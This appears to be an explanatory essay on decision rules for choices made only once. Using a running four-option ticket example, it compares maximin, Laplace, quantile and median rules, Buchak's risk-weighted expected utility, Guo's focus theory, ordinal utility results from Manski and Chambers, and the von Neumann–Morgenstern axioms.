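- **Symmetry:** relabelling the states or the options makes no difference.
- **Domination:** an option that is better in every state ranks higher.
- **Added options:** a new option does not change how the old ones rank against each other.
- **Common bonus:** adding the same amount to every option in a state does not change the ranking.
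- **Duplicate states:** splitting a state in two does not change the ranking if every option brings the same in both halves.

Milnor showed that the Laplace rule is the only one that meets the conditions on ordering, symmetry, domination, added options and common bonuses. But it fails the condition on duplicate states, as the coloured tickets show, so no rule meets all six.

A small case shows why these conditions lead to averaging even in a one-time choice. One option brings 8 in the first of two states and 2 in the second, and the other brings 5 in both. Subtracting 5 from both options in the first state and 2 from both in the second is a negative common bonus, so it should not change how the options rank. It leaves the first option with 3 and 0 and the second with 0 and 3. By symmetry the agent must be indifferent between these, so it must also have been indifferent between the original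 options, which have the same average.

An agent can resist the argument by rejecting the condition on common bonuses, which maximin and Hurwicz's rule both fail. Suppose someone promises the agent an extra 7 if the ticket is A or C, whichever option it takes. Safe then brings 11, 4 and 11, while Balanced brings 10 in every state, so maximin switches from Safe to Balanced. The promise adds the same amount to both options, which gives an agent that averages no reason to switch, but an agent that wants a guarantee has one because Balanced now has the certain result. The condition is therefore not a neutral test, since anyone who accepts it has already agreed that the agent should look at the differences between options in each state and not at how good or bad the final results are.

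Gustafsson proves a similar theorem without mentioning bonuses. In place of Milnor's condition on domination he uses statewise dominance, which is stronger because it also covers options that tie in some states. His proof works like this, with the numbers from Long shot:

1. In a table with two states, one option brings 20 and 1 and another brings 1 and 20. The agent knows nothing that favours either state, so it is indifferent.
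2. Split the second state in two. The options now bring 20, 1, 1 and 1, 20, 20. If duplicate states make no difference, the agent is still indifferent.
3. Compare 1, 20, 20 with 20, 20, 1. They differ only in which state brings the 1, so the agent is indifferent between these as well.
4. The agent must therefore be indifferent between 20, 1, 1 and 20, 20, 1, even though the second of these is better in one state and never worse.

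The proof also assumes transitivity and the condition on added options. Hurwicz used similar reasoning but drew a different conclusion, in a result he later published in a tidier form with the economist Kenneth Arrow. His version of dominance allows ties like the one in step 4. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* shows that if the agent accepts such ties, only the best and worst outcomes of an option can matter. The essay favours Hurwicz's approach but considers this restriction too severe. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that the problem arises because someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weight the outcomes in the middle.

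Each rule gives up something different:

| Rule | Condition on Milnor's list that it breaks | Does it always respect statewise dominance? |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximin** | Common bonus | No |
| **Hurwicz's rule** | Common bonus | No |
| **Minimax regret** | Added options | No |
| **Laplace rule** | Duplicate states | Yes |

Leximin respects dominance, but only by letting duplicate states affect how it ranks options. Gustafsson concludes that the usual objection to the Laplace rule, that it depends on how the agent divides up the states, would rule out every plausible rule for decisions under ignorance. One remedy he considers is to separate two states only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. But someone could always offer a bet on the colour of the ticket, or on any other detail, so there would be a huge number of states.

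An agent that knows the probabilities does not have this difficulty. If it splits state A by colour, the probabilities of the two halves still add up to 0.6, so every expected utility stays the same. It also has no reason to treat A and C symmetrically, since A is six times as likely. Expected utility then meets all of Milnor's conditions except symmetry between states, provided that every state has a probability above zero. The difficulty shown by the theorems therefore comes from not knowing the probabilities, rather than from choosing only once.

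The agent could restore symmetry by numbering the ten tickets and treating each one as a state. The tickets are equally likely, so relabelling them should make no difference. Milnor's conditions then require the agent to rank options by their plain average over the ten tickets. This average is the expected utility, and Balanced has the highest, at 5.1. An agent that knows the probabilities and still prefers another option has to reject one of those conditions, most naturally the one on common bonuses.

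### Ranking by a fixed point of the distribution

To see how a quantile rule works, arrange the ten tickets from the worst result to the best, separately for each option:

| Option | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Likely** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Balanced** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
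| **Long shot** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

A *quantile rule* fixes a point *q* along this line and picks the option with the highest utility there. An option's utility at that point, its *q*-quantile, is the lowest utility *x* for which the probability of getting *x* or less is at least *q*. The rule picks Safe when *q* is at most 0.4, Likely above 0.4 and up to 0.7, Balanced above 0.7 and up to 0.9, and Long shot above 0.9. The median is the 0.5-quantile, so an agent that ranks options by their medians picks Likely.

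The median has some appeal for a single choice because the agent has at least an even chance of getting the median or better, and the median is normally a result that could occur. Likely offers a 0.6 chance of 6, while no other option has an even chance of more than 4. Someone who wants the best result they can reasonably count on might think medians are the right thing to compare.

But the rule ignores every other point on the line. If Likely brought −1,000 instead of 0 in states B and C, its median would still be 6. A small change in probability can also change the median a lot. If the probability of state A fell from 51% to 49%, the median of Likely would drop from 6 to 0. Choosing only once also gives the agent no reason to look at the middle of the line. A more cautious agent could use the 0.25 point and take Safe, and a more ambitious one could use the 0.8 point and take Balanced.

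### Giving more weight to worse results

In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a rule that uses the whole distribution but lets the agent care more about the worse results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the motive with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but would need a very large possible gain before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility can represent the second drinker's preference only by treating the second cup as less valuable than the first, even though this drinker claims to value them equally.

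*Risk-weighted expected utility* keeps the value of the outcomes separate from the attitude to risk. Arrange an option's possible utilities from worst to best, as *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of getting at least *u*ᵢ. Then:

REU(*f*) = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

The agent starts with the guaranteed minimum and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. The function *r* supplies the weights. It never falls as the probability rises, and it goes from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², unlikely improvements count for less than their probability:

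- Safe: 4
- Likely: 0 + (0.6² × 6) = 2.16
- Balanced: 3 + (0.3² × 7) = 3.63
- Long shot: 1 + (0.1² × 19) = 1.19

Safe now has the highest score. A milder weighting can put Balanced first again, with a score of about 4.15 if *r*(*p*) = *p*¹·⁵. An agent that gives extra weight to unlikely improvements, for instance by using the square root of *p*, chooses Long shot.

Several of the earlier rules are extreme cases of the same formula. If *r* is 0 for every probability below 1, the agent gives no credit for an improvement that might not happen, and the formula becomes maximin. If *r* equals α for every probability between 0 and 1, the formula becomes Hurwicz's rule. If *r* jumps from 0 to 1 just above one half, the agent ranks options by their medians. The rules differ in how much credit the agent gives an uncertain improvement. Under expected utility, the credit is proportional to the improvement's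 probability, and a defender of averaging has to explain why this is the right amount.

With *p*² as the weighting, the choice can also depend on the number of draws. An option's score under this weighting equals the average of the worse of two draws. For a single draw, Balanced scores 3.63, below Safe. If the agent instead commits to one option for a hundred separate draws and cares about the total, Safe brings 400. Balanced averages 510, and its total usually falls within about 30 of that, so the worse of two such totals averages roughly 490. The agent would take Safe once but Balanced for the series. This gives some support to the idea that a single choice is special, but only for an agent that already gives less weight to unlikely gains.

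Much of the evidence that people weigh results in this way comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the first, people choose between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. In the second, they choose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people prefer the 10% chance of $5 million in the first choice and the certain $1 million in the second.

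No utilities can make both preferences agree with expected utility. On a scale where winning nothing has a utility of 0 and $1 million has a utility of 1, the first preference requires $5 million to have a utility above 1.1, and the second requires it to be below 1.1. Buchak's formula can match both preferences. With *p*² as the weighting and a utility of 2 for $5 million, the preferred option scores 0.02 against 0.0121 in the first choice, and 1 against 0.9901 in the second.

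Defenders of expected utility often reply that the outcomes need a fuller description. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than just getting nothing, because the person will regret the choice. This is plausible for many people, but the Encyclopedia points out that decision theory could become trivial if any awkward preference can be explained by redescribing the outcomes.

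Allais suggested that people care about how spread out the possible utilities are, as well as about their average. A simple version of this idea subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from the expected utility. Balanced has a standard deviation of about 3.2. With a multiple of 0.7, it scores about 2.9, while an option that is certain to bring 3 scores 3. But Balanced never brings less than 3 and may bring 10, so a penalty for spread can lead an agent to reject an option that dominates the alternative. Buchak's rule avoids this error as long as more probable improvements always get more weight.

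Buchak's rule fails the condition on common bonuses, since promising 7 on an A or C ticket raises the score of Balanced to 10 but that of Safe to only 7.43. Critics also argue that people who follow such rules may turn down free information or make plans they later want to abandon. Both of these problems require at least two decisions in a row, so it is not obvious that they should worry someone who chooses only once.

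### Judging each option by one state

The management researcher Peijun Guo presented a theory specifically for one-time choices in 2011. In *Newsvendor Models for Innovative Products with One-Shot Decision Theory*, Guo and Ma apply it to a retailer who must order a new product before the selling season and cannot reorder. They mention the skiwear supplier Sport Obermeyer, which ships its products in September but must commit to them well before February. Guo and Ma object to models based on expected profit, which take every possible level of demand into account, because "there is one and only one demand that will appear" when the season comes. They conclude that the retailer should pick one level of demand for each order size and judge the order by that alone.

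The theory requires a *possibility* and a *satisfaction* for each outcome, both between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, possibilities don't have to add up to 1. A possibility of 1 means that a state would be quite normal, not certain, and a possibility of 0 means that it would be abnormal but could still happen. Guo and Ma prefer this scale because experts may be able to make rough judgements about a new product even without a sales history from which to estimate probabilities.

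When an agent does have probabilities, it can convert them with a method from Wang (2017), in *Theoretical Approaches to One-Shot Games and Their Applications*. It divides each probability by the largest one, and rescales the utilities so that the lowest in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The running example then looks like this:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
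| **Relative likelihood** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| **Satisfaction with Safe** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Satisfaction with Likely** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Satisfaction with Balanced** | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| **Satisfaction with Long shot** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The agent first chooses a *focus* for each option, which is the state by which it will judge that option. Guo's original theory has twelve kinds of focus, of which Guo and Ma use four. Let π be the relative likelihood of a state and *v* the satisfaction that the option brings there:

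- An **active** agent looks for a likely and satisfying state, by making the smaller of π and *v* as large as possible.
- A **passive** agent looks for a likely but unsatisfying state, by making the larger of 1 − π and *v* as small as possible.
- An **apprehensive** agent looks for an unlikely and unsatisfying state, by making the larger of π and *v* as small as possible.
- A **daring** agent looks for an unlikely but satisfying state, by making the larger of π and 1 − *v* as small as possible.

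For example, an active agent that considers Balanced finds that the smaller of the two numbers is 0.15 in state A, 0.5 in state B and 0.15 in state C, so its focus is B. If states tie, active and daring agents use the more satisfying one, and passive and apprehensive agents use the less satisfying one. The agent then compares the options by their satisfaction at the focus and takes the highest:

| Type of agent | Safe | Likely | Balanced | Long shot | Choice |
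|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Active** | 0.2 (A or B) | 0.3 (A) | 0.5 (B) | 1 (C) | Long shot |
| **Passive** | 0.2 (A) | 0.3 (A) | 0.15 (A) | 0.05 (A) | Likely |
| **Apprehensive** | 0.2 (C) | 0 (C) | 0.15 (C) | 0.05 (B) | Safe |
| **Daring** | 0.2 (B or C) | 0.3 (A) | 0.5 (B) | 1 (C) | Long shot |

None of the four takes Balanced, which has the highest expected utility.

This is somewhat plausible as an account of how people think. Wang suggests that someone who buys a lottery ticket is thinking about an unlikely large gain, and that someone who buys insurance is thinking about a large loss, even if it is improbable. In a later version of the theory, presented in *Focus theory of choice* (Guo, 2019), the agent again judges each action by one event, which combines a relatively high probability with a relatively high or low payoff. People may well focus on a vivid possibility in this way,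 but the theory needs a further argument to show that they should.

The fact that only one state will occur does not seem a strong enough reason to leave the other tickets out of the calculation. As the first section explained, only one state occurs in each draw of a series too. The agent also doesn't know which state will occur, so the other tickets remain possible, and ignoring them does not make them less likely.

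Under this theory, an active agent judges Long shot by its result in state C and Balanced by its result in state B. No ticket can be both B and C, so the agent is comparing two results that could never be alternatives to each other. Someone who takes the single outcome seriously should want to compare the options on the same ticket.

Choosing a separate focus for each option can also lead the agent to reject an option in favour of one it dominates. Suppose a new option brings 4, 4 and 20 in states A, B and C, while Long shot brings 1, 1 and 20. An active agent focuses on state A or B when it considers the new option, because the satisfaction of 0.2 there is slightly higher than the relative likelihood of state C. It therefore gives the new option a score of 0.2 and Long shot a score of 1, and chooses Long shot.

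The choice can also depend on how finely the agent divides the states, even though it has probabilities for them. If it numbers the six A tickets and treats each as a separate state, B becomes the most likely state, at 0.3 against 0.1 for each of the others. A passive agent then focuses on B for every option and switches from Likely to Balanced. Numbering the tickets does not affect expected utility, any quantile or Buchak's rule.

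An agent could avoid comparing results from different tickets by judging all the options only in the most likely state, A. It would then choose Likely, which brings the most in A. But this would ignore the 0.4 probability of drawing another ticket, in which case Likely brings nothing.

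## How much must the utility numbers mean for each rule to work?

The rules in the last section took the numbers in the table as given. Under expected utility, the gap between 4 and 10 counts six times as much as the gap between 3 and 4. But an agent may know that it prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam without knowing which of the two gaps is larger. Such an agent can use only rules that depend on nothing more than the order of the numbers.

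### Hardness and temperature

The Mohs scale gives one mineral a higher number than another if the first can scratch the second but the second cannot scratch the first. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any other numbers would do equally well if they kept the same order. Hardness on this scale is therefore ordinal, so although talc has 1 and topaz has 8, this does not mean that topaz is eight times as hard.

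Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an *interval scale*, where the relative sizes of differences also carry information. The zero and the size of a degree are conventions, and Fahrenheit uses different ones. But a rise from 10 to 20 °C is twice as large as a rise from 20 to 25 °C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. An interval scale allows you to change the numbers only by multiplying them all by the same positive number, adding the same number to them all, or both.

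A table by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, matches these scales with suitable statistics, including the median for ordinal scales and the arithmetic mean for interval scales. Expected utility is a mean, so it matters which kind of scale the utilities are on. The Encyclopedia shows this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If being dry with an umbrella has a utility of 5, being wet 0 and being dry without an umbrella 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. Changing the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8 keeps their order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

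### Relabelling the four options

The running example contains seven different utilities: 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20. An agent that only ranks outcomes could replace them with any seven numbers in the same order. Here are three ways to do it:

- **Squares:** 0, 1, 9, 16, 36, 100, 400
- **Ranks:** 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
- **Clusters:** 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 1, 1.01, 1.02

Each relabelling leads to a different choice by expected utility:

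| Option | Original | Squares | Ranks | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | 16 | **3** | 0.03 |
| **Likely** | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2.4 | **0.60** |
| **Balanced** | **5.1** | 36.3 | 2.9 | 0.317 |
| **Long shot** | 2.9 | **40.9** | 1.5 | 0.111 |

Each option ranks first once, so four agents could agree on the order of all the outcomes and on all the probabilities, maximise expected utility, and still make four different choices.

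The comparison between Balanced and Safe shows where the extra information comes in. Balanced is 0.7 less likely than Safe to reach 4, and 0.3 more likely to reach 6 and 10. The difference between their expected utilities is therefore:

0.3 × (gap from 4 to 10) − 0.7 × (gap from 3 to 4)

Balanced is better than Safe if the first gap is more than about 2.33 times the second. The first gap is six times the second on the original numbers but only twice the second on the ranks, so Safe overtakes Balanced when ranks are used. Unlike a ranking, an interval scale fixes this ratio. Converting the original utilities as if from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the four averages to 39.2, 38.48, 41.18 and 37.22, and Balanced is still first.

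If one option stochastically dominates another, it has the higher expected utility regardless of the size of the gaps between outcomes. In any other pair with different distributions, each option is more likely than the other to reach some utility level, and a large enough gap just below that level gives that option the higher expected utility. None of the four options stochastically dominates another, so the order of the outcomes alone does not determine which of any two has the higher expected utility.

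The other rules divide into two groups:

| Rule | Original | Squares | Ranks | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimax regret** | Long shot | Long shot | Safe | Safe |
| **Hurwicz, α = 0.15** | Balanced | Long shot | Safe | Balanced |
| **Laplace** | Long shot | Long shot | Safe or Balanced | Balanced |
| **Buchak's rule, *r*(*p*) = *p*²** | Safe | Balanced | Safe | Likely |
| **Maximin** | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
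| **Median** | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| **Maximax** | Long shot | Long shot | Long shot | Long shot |

The first four rules add, subtract or multiply utilities, so they depend on the sizes of the gaps between them. An agent that gives up expected utility because its utilities only rank outcomes has the same reason to give up these rules. Maximin, the median and maximax each select one outcome from every option and compare the selected outcomes, so they need only the order of the utilities. Preferring the option that is more likely to come out ahead also needs only the order, since the agent checks which utility is higher in each state. That rule picks Likely under every relabelling that preserves the order, although it can produce cyclic preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

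### When there are only two outcomes

Expected utility makes do with a ranking in one special case. Suppose that every option can lead only to a good outcome with utility *g* or a bad one with utility *b*. If an option has a probability *p* of the good outcome, its expected utility is:

*b* + *p* × (*g* − *b*)

Because *g* is higher than *b*, this increases with *p* whatever the two numbers are. The agent should make the better outcome as likely as possible, and it can work that out without an interval scale.

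For example, suppose the numbers in the running example are coins, and a traveller needs six coins for the last ferry home. Fewer than six are useless to her, and so are any left over. Likely gives her a 0.6 chance of getting home, Balanced 0.3, Long shot 0.1 and Safe none, so she should take Likely. If the fare were 4 coins, she should take Safe; if it were 10, Balanced; and if it were 20, Long shot.

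A person with one chance at a single goal can therefore give "maximise utility" a clear meaning, but only if nothing else matters to her. Suppose the traveller could spend four coins on a bed in a hostel if she misses the ferry. Safe now guarantees the hostel, while Likely gives her a 0.6 chance of getting home and a 0.4 chance of a night on the street. Safe has the higher expected utility only if the hostel's utility is more than 0.6 of the way from the street's to home's. She cannot work out whether it is from her ranking of the three outcomes alone. She could ask herself what chance of getting home she would accept in exchange for the hostel, which is how decision theorists obtain an interval scale from preferences between lotteries.

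### Manski's ordinal rules

The economist Charles Manski asked whether any sensible rules for uncertain choices lead to the same choice whenever the utility numbers change but their order does not. *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski 1986), a working paper published as a journal article in 1988, studied two such rules.

The quantile rule, for any fixed point *q* strictly between 0 and 1, requires only the order of the outcomes. A relabelling changes the numbers but keeps the ten tickets in the same order from worst to best, so the outcome at point *q* stays the same. For instance, squaring the numbers changes the median of Likely from 6 to 36, but it is still the highest of the four medians.

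The other rule picks the option with the highest probability of exceeding a critical level of utility. With a critical level of 4, the agent takes Likely, which has a 0.6 chance of exceeding it. Manski's proof that relabelling makes no difference requires the agent to relabel the critical level too. If the agent squares the utilities but leaves the level at 4, Safe and Balanced are both certain to exceed it and tie for first. An agent can avoid this mistake by using an outcome as its standard, such as "better than a night in the hostel", instead of a number.

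Manski traces this rule back to the mathematician Harald Cramér in 1930. Kenneth Arrow observed in 1951 that it is a special case of expected utility, in which every outcome above the critical level has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0. The agent then distinguishes only two kinds of outcome. That suits the traveller with a ferry to catch, but the rule discards information that matters to someone who also cares how far above or below the level the result falls.

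Both rules respect dominance only in a weak sense. They never rank an option below one that it stochastically dominates, but they may rank the two equally. An option that brings 6, 5 and 5 in the three states dominates Likely, yet both have a median of 6. Manski's remedy is to compare a sequence of quantiles. The agent compares medians first and, if they tie, another quantile such as 0.25, where the new option has 5 and Likely has 0. If the sequence is long enough to tell any two distributions apart, the agent always prefers an option that dominates. But later quantiles matter only when the earlier ones tie. If Likely brought 6.01 in state A, it would win on the median despite its zeros.

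Manski also shows that an agent can be cautious without an interval scale. Economists usually describe caution about money by the curvature of a utility function, but a ranking has no particular curvature. Manski compares the probabilities that two options will end at or below each level. The riskier option has the higher probability up to some level and the lower probability beyond it, although the two may be equal in places. Balanced is riskier than Safe by this test, and relabelling cannot change that. If an agent using one quantile accepts the riskier of two options, an agent using a higher quantile will accept it too. So a ranking of outcomes and a choice of *q* are enough to describe how cautious the agent is.

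### Conditions that lead to quantiles

Manski did not claim that his rules were better than expected utility, and he gave no axioms for them. The economist Christopher Chambers later found conditions that only quantiles meet. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, considers rules that give each probability distribution a score, and requires three things:

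- **Ordinal covariance:** if the agent relabels all the utilities with a continuous, strictly increasing function, the score changes by the same function.
- **Monotonicity:** an option that stochastically dominates another never has a lower score.
- **Semicontinuity:** when a series of distributions approaches a limit, the score cannot jump in one particular direction at the limit.

The average violates ordinal covariance. Squaring Balanced's utilities and then averaging them gives 36.3, but squaring their average gives 26.01. The median satisfies it, since taking the median before or after squaring gives 9.

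Semicontinuity only settles which median the rule uses when there is more than one. With an even chance of 0 or 10, every number from 0 to 10 divides the distribution in half, so the rule needs a convention. The median stays at 10 as the probability of 10 falls towards one half, and at 0 as that probability rises towards one half. Chambers requires upper semicontinuity. *One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022) restates his theorem with lower semicontinuity, which makes the median 0 in this example. The quantiles in the last section use the same convention.

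A step in their proof shows why ordinal covariance is so demanding. Suppose a rule gives Balanced a score of 5.1, and we then relabel the utilities so that 3 and 10 stay the same but 5.1 becomes 6. Balanced still yields 3 or 10 with the same probabilities, so its score must still be 5.1. But ordinal covariance requires the score to become 6. The rule can avoid this contradiction only by giving Balanced a score of 3 or 10.

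Next, the rule must use the same point for every option. Suppose a spinner is equally likely to stop anywhere between 0 and 1 and pays the number it stops on. If the rule scores this option at 0.5, it uses the median. Relabelling can turn the spinner's distribution into any other bounded distribution without gaps, and the score is relabelled in the same way, so the rule uses the median there too. Distributions with gaps, like the four in the example, need a longer argument.

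Fadina and colleagues derive quantiles from a single condition. Any continuous relabelling of the utilities that never reverses their order must change the score in the same way, even if it merges several levels into one. Respect for dominance follows from this condition. The result holds for any collection of distributions that includes all those with bounded utilities. If the score must also change in the same way when the scale is reversed, only the median remains, at least for distributions without gaps.

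Their condition is stronger than a ranking of outcomes can justify, because merging levels discards some of the ranking. An agent that prefers 6 to 4 has no obvious reason to care what it would choose if it were indifferent between them. Chambers's version uses only relabellings that keep every distinction, and most people would accept its other main condition anyway. His version therefore seems the better argument for quantiles.

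Other rules besides quantiles work with a ranking, and neither theorem excludes them. Manski's critical-level rule is one example, since its score is a probability and not a utility that the agent could relabel. But if the critical level is 4, it treats a guaranteed 6 and a guaranteed 10 as equally good, so it does not rank constant options correctly. A sequence of quantiles does rank them correctly, but has no single score. Pairwise comparison depends on which tickets bring which results, while the theorems cover only rules that depend on each option's distribution alone.

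### Quantiles from preferences between options

The theorems so far begin with a probability for every result. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, begins instead with an agent's preferences between options, in Savage's framework of states and outcomes. She considers options with finitely many outcomes and states five axioms:

1. **Ordering:** the agent can compare any two options, and its preferences do not run in a circle.
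2. **Pivotal monotonicity:** every option has one outcome that decides how good it is. Other outcomes may change freely as long as the better ones stay at least as good as it and the worse ones do not become better than it. Replacing the deciding outcome with a better one, in the same way, improves the option.
3. **Comparative probability:** suppose the agent would rather have a better outcome in one event and a worse one in another than the other way round. Changing what happens outside the two events never makes it strictly prefer the opposite.
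4. **Non-degeneracy:** the agent strictly prefers some option to another.
5. **Event continuity:** the agent can divide the states into finitely many pieces so small that a change on any one of them does not overturn a strict preference between certain two-outcome options.

The second axiom matters most. For an agent that uses medians, the deciding outcome of Balanced is the 3 it brings in states A and C. The 10 in state B could be any number from 3 upwards without changing the median.

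Rostek proves that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks options by some fixed quantile, with maximin and maximax as the lowest and highest cases. The theorem needs a technical condition on the outcomes, which always holds if there are finitely many. The agent's preferences determine the quantile uniquely and, except in the two extreme cases, the probabilities as well. They determine only the order of the utilities. The axioms don't refer to repeated choices. Except in the extreme cases, they require infinitely many states, so the box of ten tickets would have to be part of a larger set of possibilities.

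In *Quantiles and Medians*, Chambers shows that for agents without probabilities, ordinal covariance and monotonicity lead to quantiles based on *capacities*, which are weights on sets of states that need not add up like probabilities. So an agent that knows neither the probabilities nor the gaps between outcomes can still rank its options.

Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, drop the requirement that the point *q* be the same at every level of utility. For example, an agent might credit an option with a level up to 3 if it has more than an even chance of exceeding that level, but require a probability above 0.7 for any higher level. Safe then scores 4, Likely and Balanced score 3, and Long shot scores 1. Bellini and Peri show that such rules follow from four conditions: monotonicity, semicontinuity, the requirement that an option sure to yield a given utility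 have that utility as its score, and a condition they call locality. Locality means that changes to the distribution entirely above or entirely below the score don't affect the score.

*Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (2024) derives the same family from different conditions. *Multiple Adjusted Quantiles* (Chambers and Miller, 2023) describes a further class of scores, for which the relevant change of scale is adding a constant to every utility. These extensions give an agent more ways to adjust its caution, but some use more than the order of the outcomes.

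### What an agent with only a ranking can do

An agent whose utility function only ranks outcomes has no well-defined expected utility to maximise. It can average whatever numbers it uses, but another set that ranks the outcomes the same way may favour a different option. The exceptions are choices where one option dominates the others and choices with only two possible outcomes. Repeating the choice a hundred times would not help, because the total utility also depends on the gaps between the numbers.

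An agent who can only rank outcomes can still use maximin, maximax or another quantile rule. Rostek suggests careers and school grades as examples of outcomes that people may be able to rank without being able to say how far apart they are. She also suggests that an adviser might use quantiles on behalf of many people, knowing only that they all prefer more to less. But a ranking of outcomes gives no reason to prefer one quantile to another.

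The median also leaves much of the ranking unused. Suppose that the agent would die in states B and C if it took Likely, and that it ranks death below every other outcome. Likely still has a median of 6, so the agent accepts a 0.4 probability of death that Safe would have avoided. This objection doesn't require an interval scale. If one treatment gives a patient a 0.6 chance of survival and another gives 0.9, the median outcome of both is survival, so the median ranks them equally. With only two possible outcomes, knowing that survival is better than death is enough to show that the second treatment is better.

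Statisticians often value the median because a few extreme measurements, which may be errors, cannot move it far. But an agent's worst outcomes are not errors, and may be what it should worry about most. Rostek accepts that quantile rules are unsuitable when the spread of outcomes matters, and that they do not capture a preference for diversification.

Using medians has another drawback when uncertainty resolves in stages. Suppose someone picks one of three boxes at random and then draws one of its three tickets. Two of the boxes contain 0, 5 and 5, and the third contains 0, 0 and 0. Five of the nine tickets bring 0, so the median of the whole gamble is 0, and an agent that uses medians prefers a certain 3. But if the agent first replaces each box with its median, it gets 5, 5 and 0, whose median is 5, and it prefers the gamble. The average is the same whether or not the agent averages each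 box first. As Manski points out, this makes expected utility easier to use for compound lotteries. An agent that uses medians would have to treat all the stages as a single draw, even if it makes only one choice.

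## Do the axioms behind expected utility apply to a choice made only once?

Averaging an agent's utilities is meaningless if they only rank outcomes. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions, they can be used to build a utility scale on which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Many people accept expected utility for one-time choices because of this theorem.

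### The axioms

A *lottery* gives each of several outcomes a probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize, and a lottery may have other lotteries as prizes. Safe, Likely, Balanced and Long shot are all lotteries.

Let *L* ≻ *M* mean that the agent prefers *L* to *M*, and *L* ≽ *M* that it either prefers *L* or is indifferent. Let *pL* + (1 − *p*)*M* be the lottery that brings *L* with probability *p* and *M* otherwise. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five axioms, which apply to all lotteries *L*, *M* and *N*:

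- **Completeness:** *L* ≽ *M* or *M* ≽ *L*. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N*.
- **Independence:** for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, *L* ≻ *M* if and only if *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≻ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*. Mixing both lotteries with the same chance of the same alternative does not change which one the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** if *L* ≻ *M* ≻ *N*, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≻ *M* ≻ *qL* + (1 − *q*)*N*. A small enough chance of something terrible does not outweigh every gain, and a small enough chance of something wonderful does not outweigh every loss.
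- **Reduction:** the agent is indifferent between a lottery with several stages and a single draw with the same overall probabilities.

When *N* is death, continuity implies that an agent would accept some risk of dying for a slightly better dinner. People accept such a risk whenever they drive to a better restaurant, so the implication is more plausible than it may seem.

### How the proof works

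Suppose that the agent in the running example has preferences between lotteries but no utility numbers yet. The best of its seven outcomes is the one Long shot brings on a C ticket, and the worst is the one Likely brings on a B or C ticket. The proof then goes like this:

1. **A higher chance of the best outcome is better.** Compare a 90% chance of the best outcome with a 50% chance, where the agent gets the worst outcome otherwise. With a hundred tickets, the two lotteries can bring the same outcome on 60 tickets and differ only on the other 40, where one brings the best outcome and the other the worst. By independence, the 60 tickets make no difference, so the agent prefers the 90% chance.
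2. **Match each outcome to a chance of the best.** The agent prefers Safe's outcome to a very small chance of the best outcome, and prefers a very large chance to Safe's outcome. Continuity ensures that some chance in between is exactly as good as Safe's outcome. By step 1 there is only one such chance. Suppose it is 20%.
3. **Substitute.** Balanced brings one outcome with probability 0.7 and a better one with probability 0.3. Suppose the agent matches these to a 15% and a 50% chance of the best. By independence, it doesn't mind if someone replaces each outcome with its matching chance.
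4. **Reduce.** Balanced is now a lottery with two stages. Its overall chance of the best outcome is (0.7 × 0.15) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.255.
5. **Compare.** The agent does the same for every option and, by step 1, prefers the one with the highest chance of the best outcome.

If the agent also matches the outcomes worth 1 and 6 in the original table to chances of 5% and 30%, the results are:

| Option | Equivalent chance of the best outcome | The same chance × 20 |
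|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 20% | 4 |
| **Likely** | 18% | 3.6 |
| **Balanced** | 25.5% | 5.1 |
| **Long shot** | 14.5% | 2.9 |

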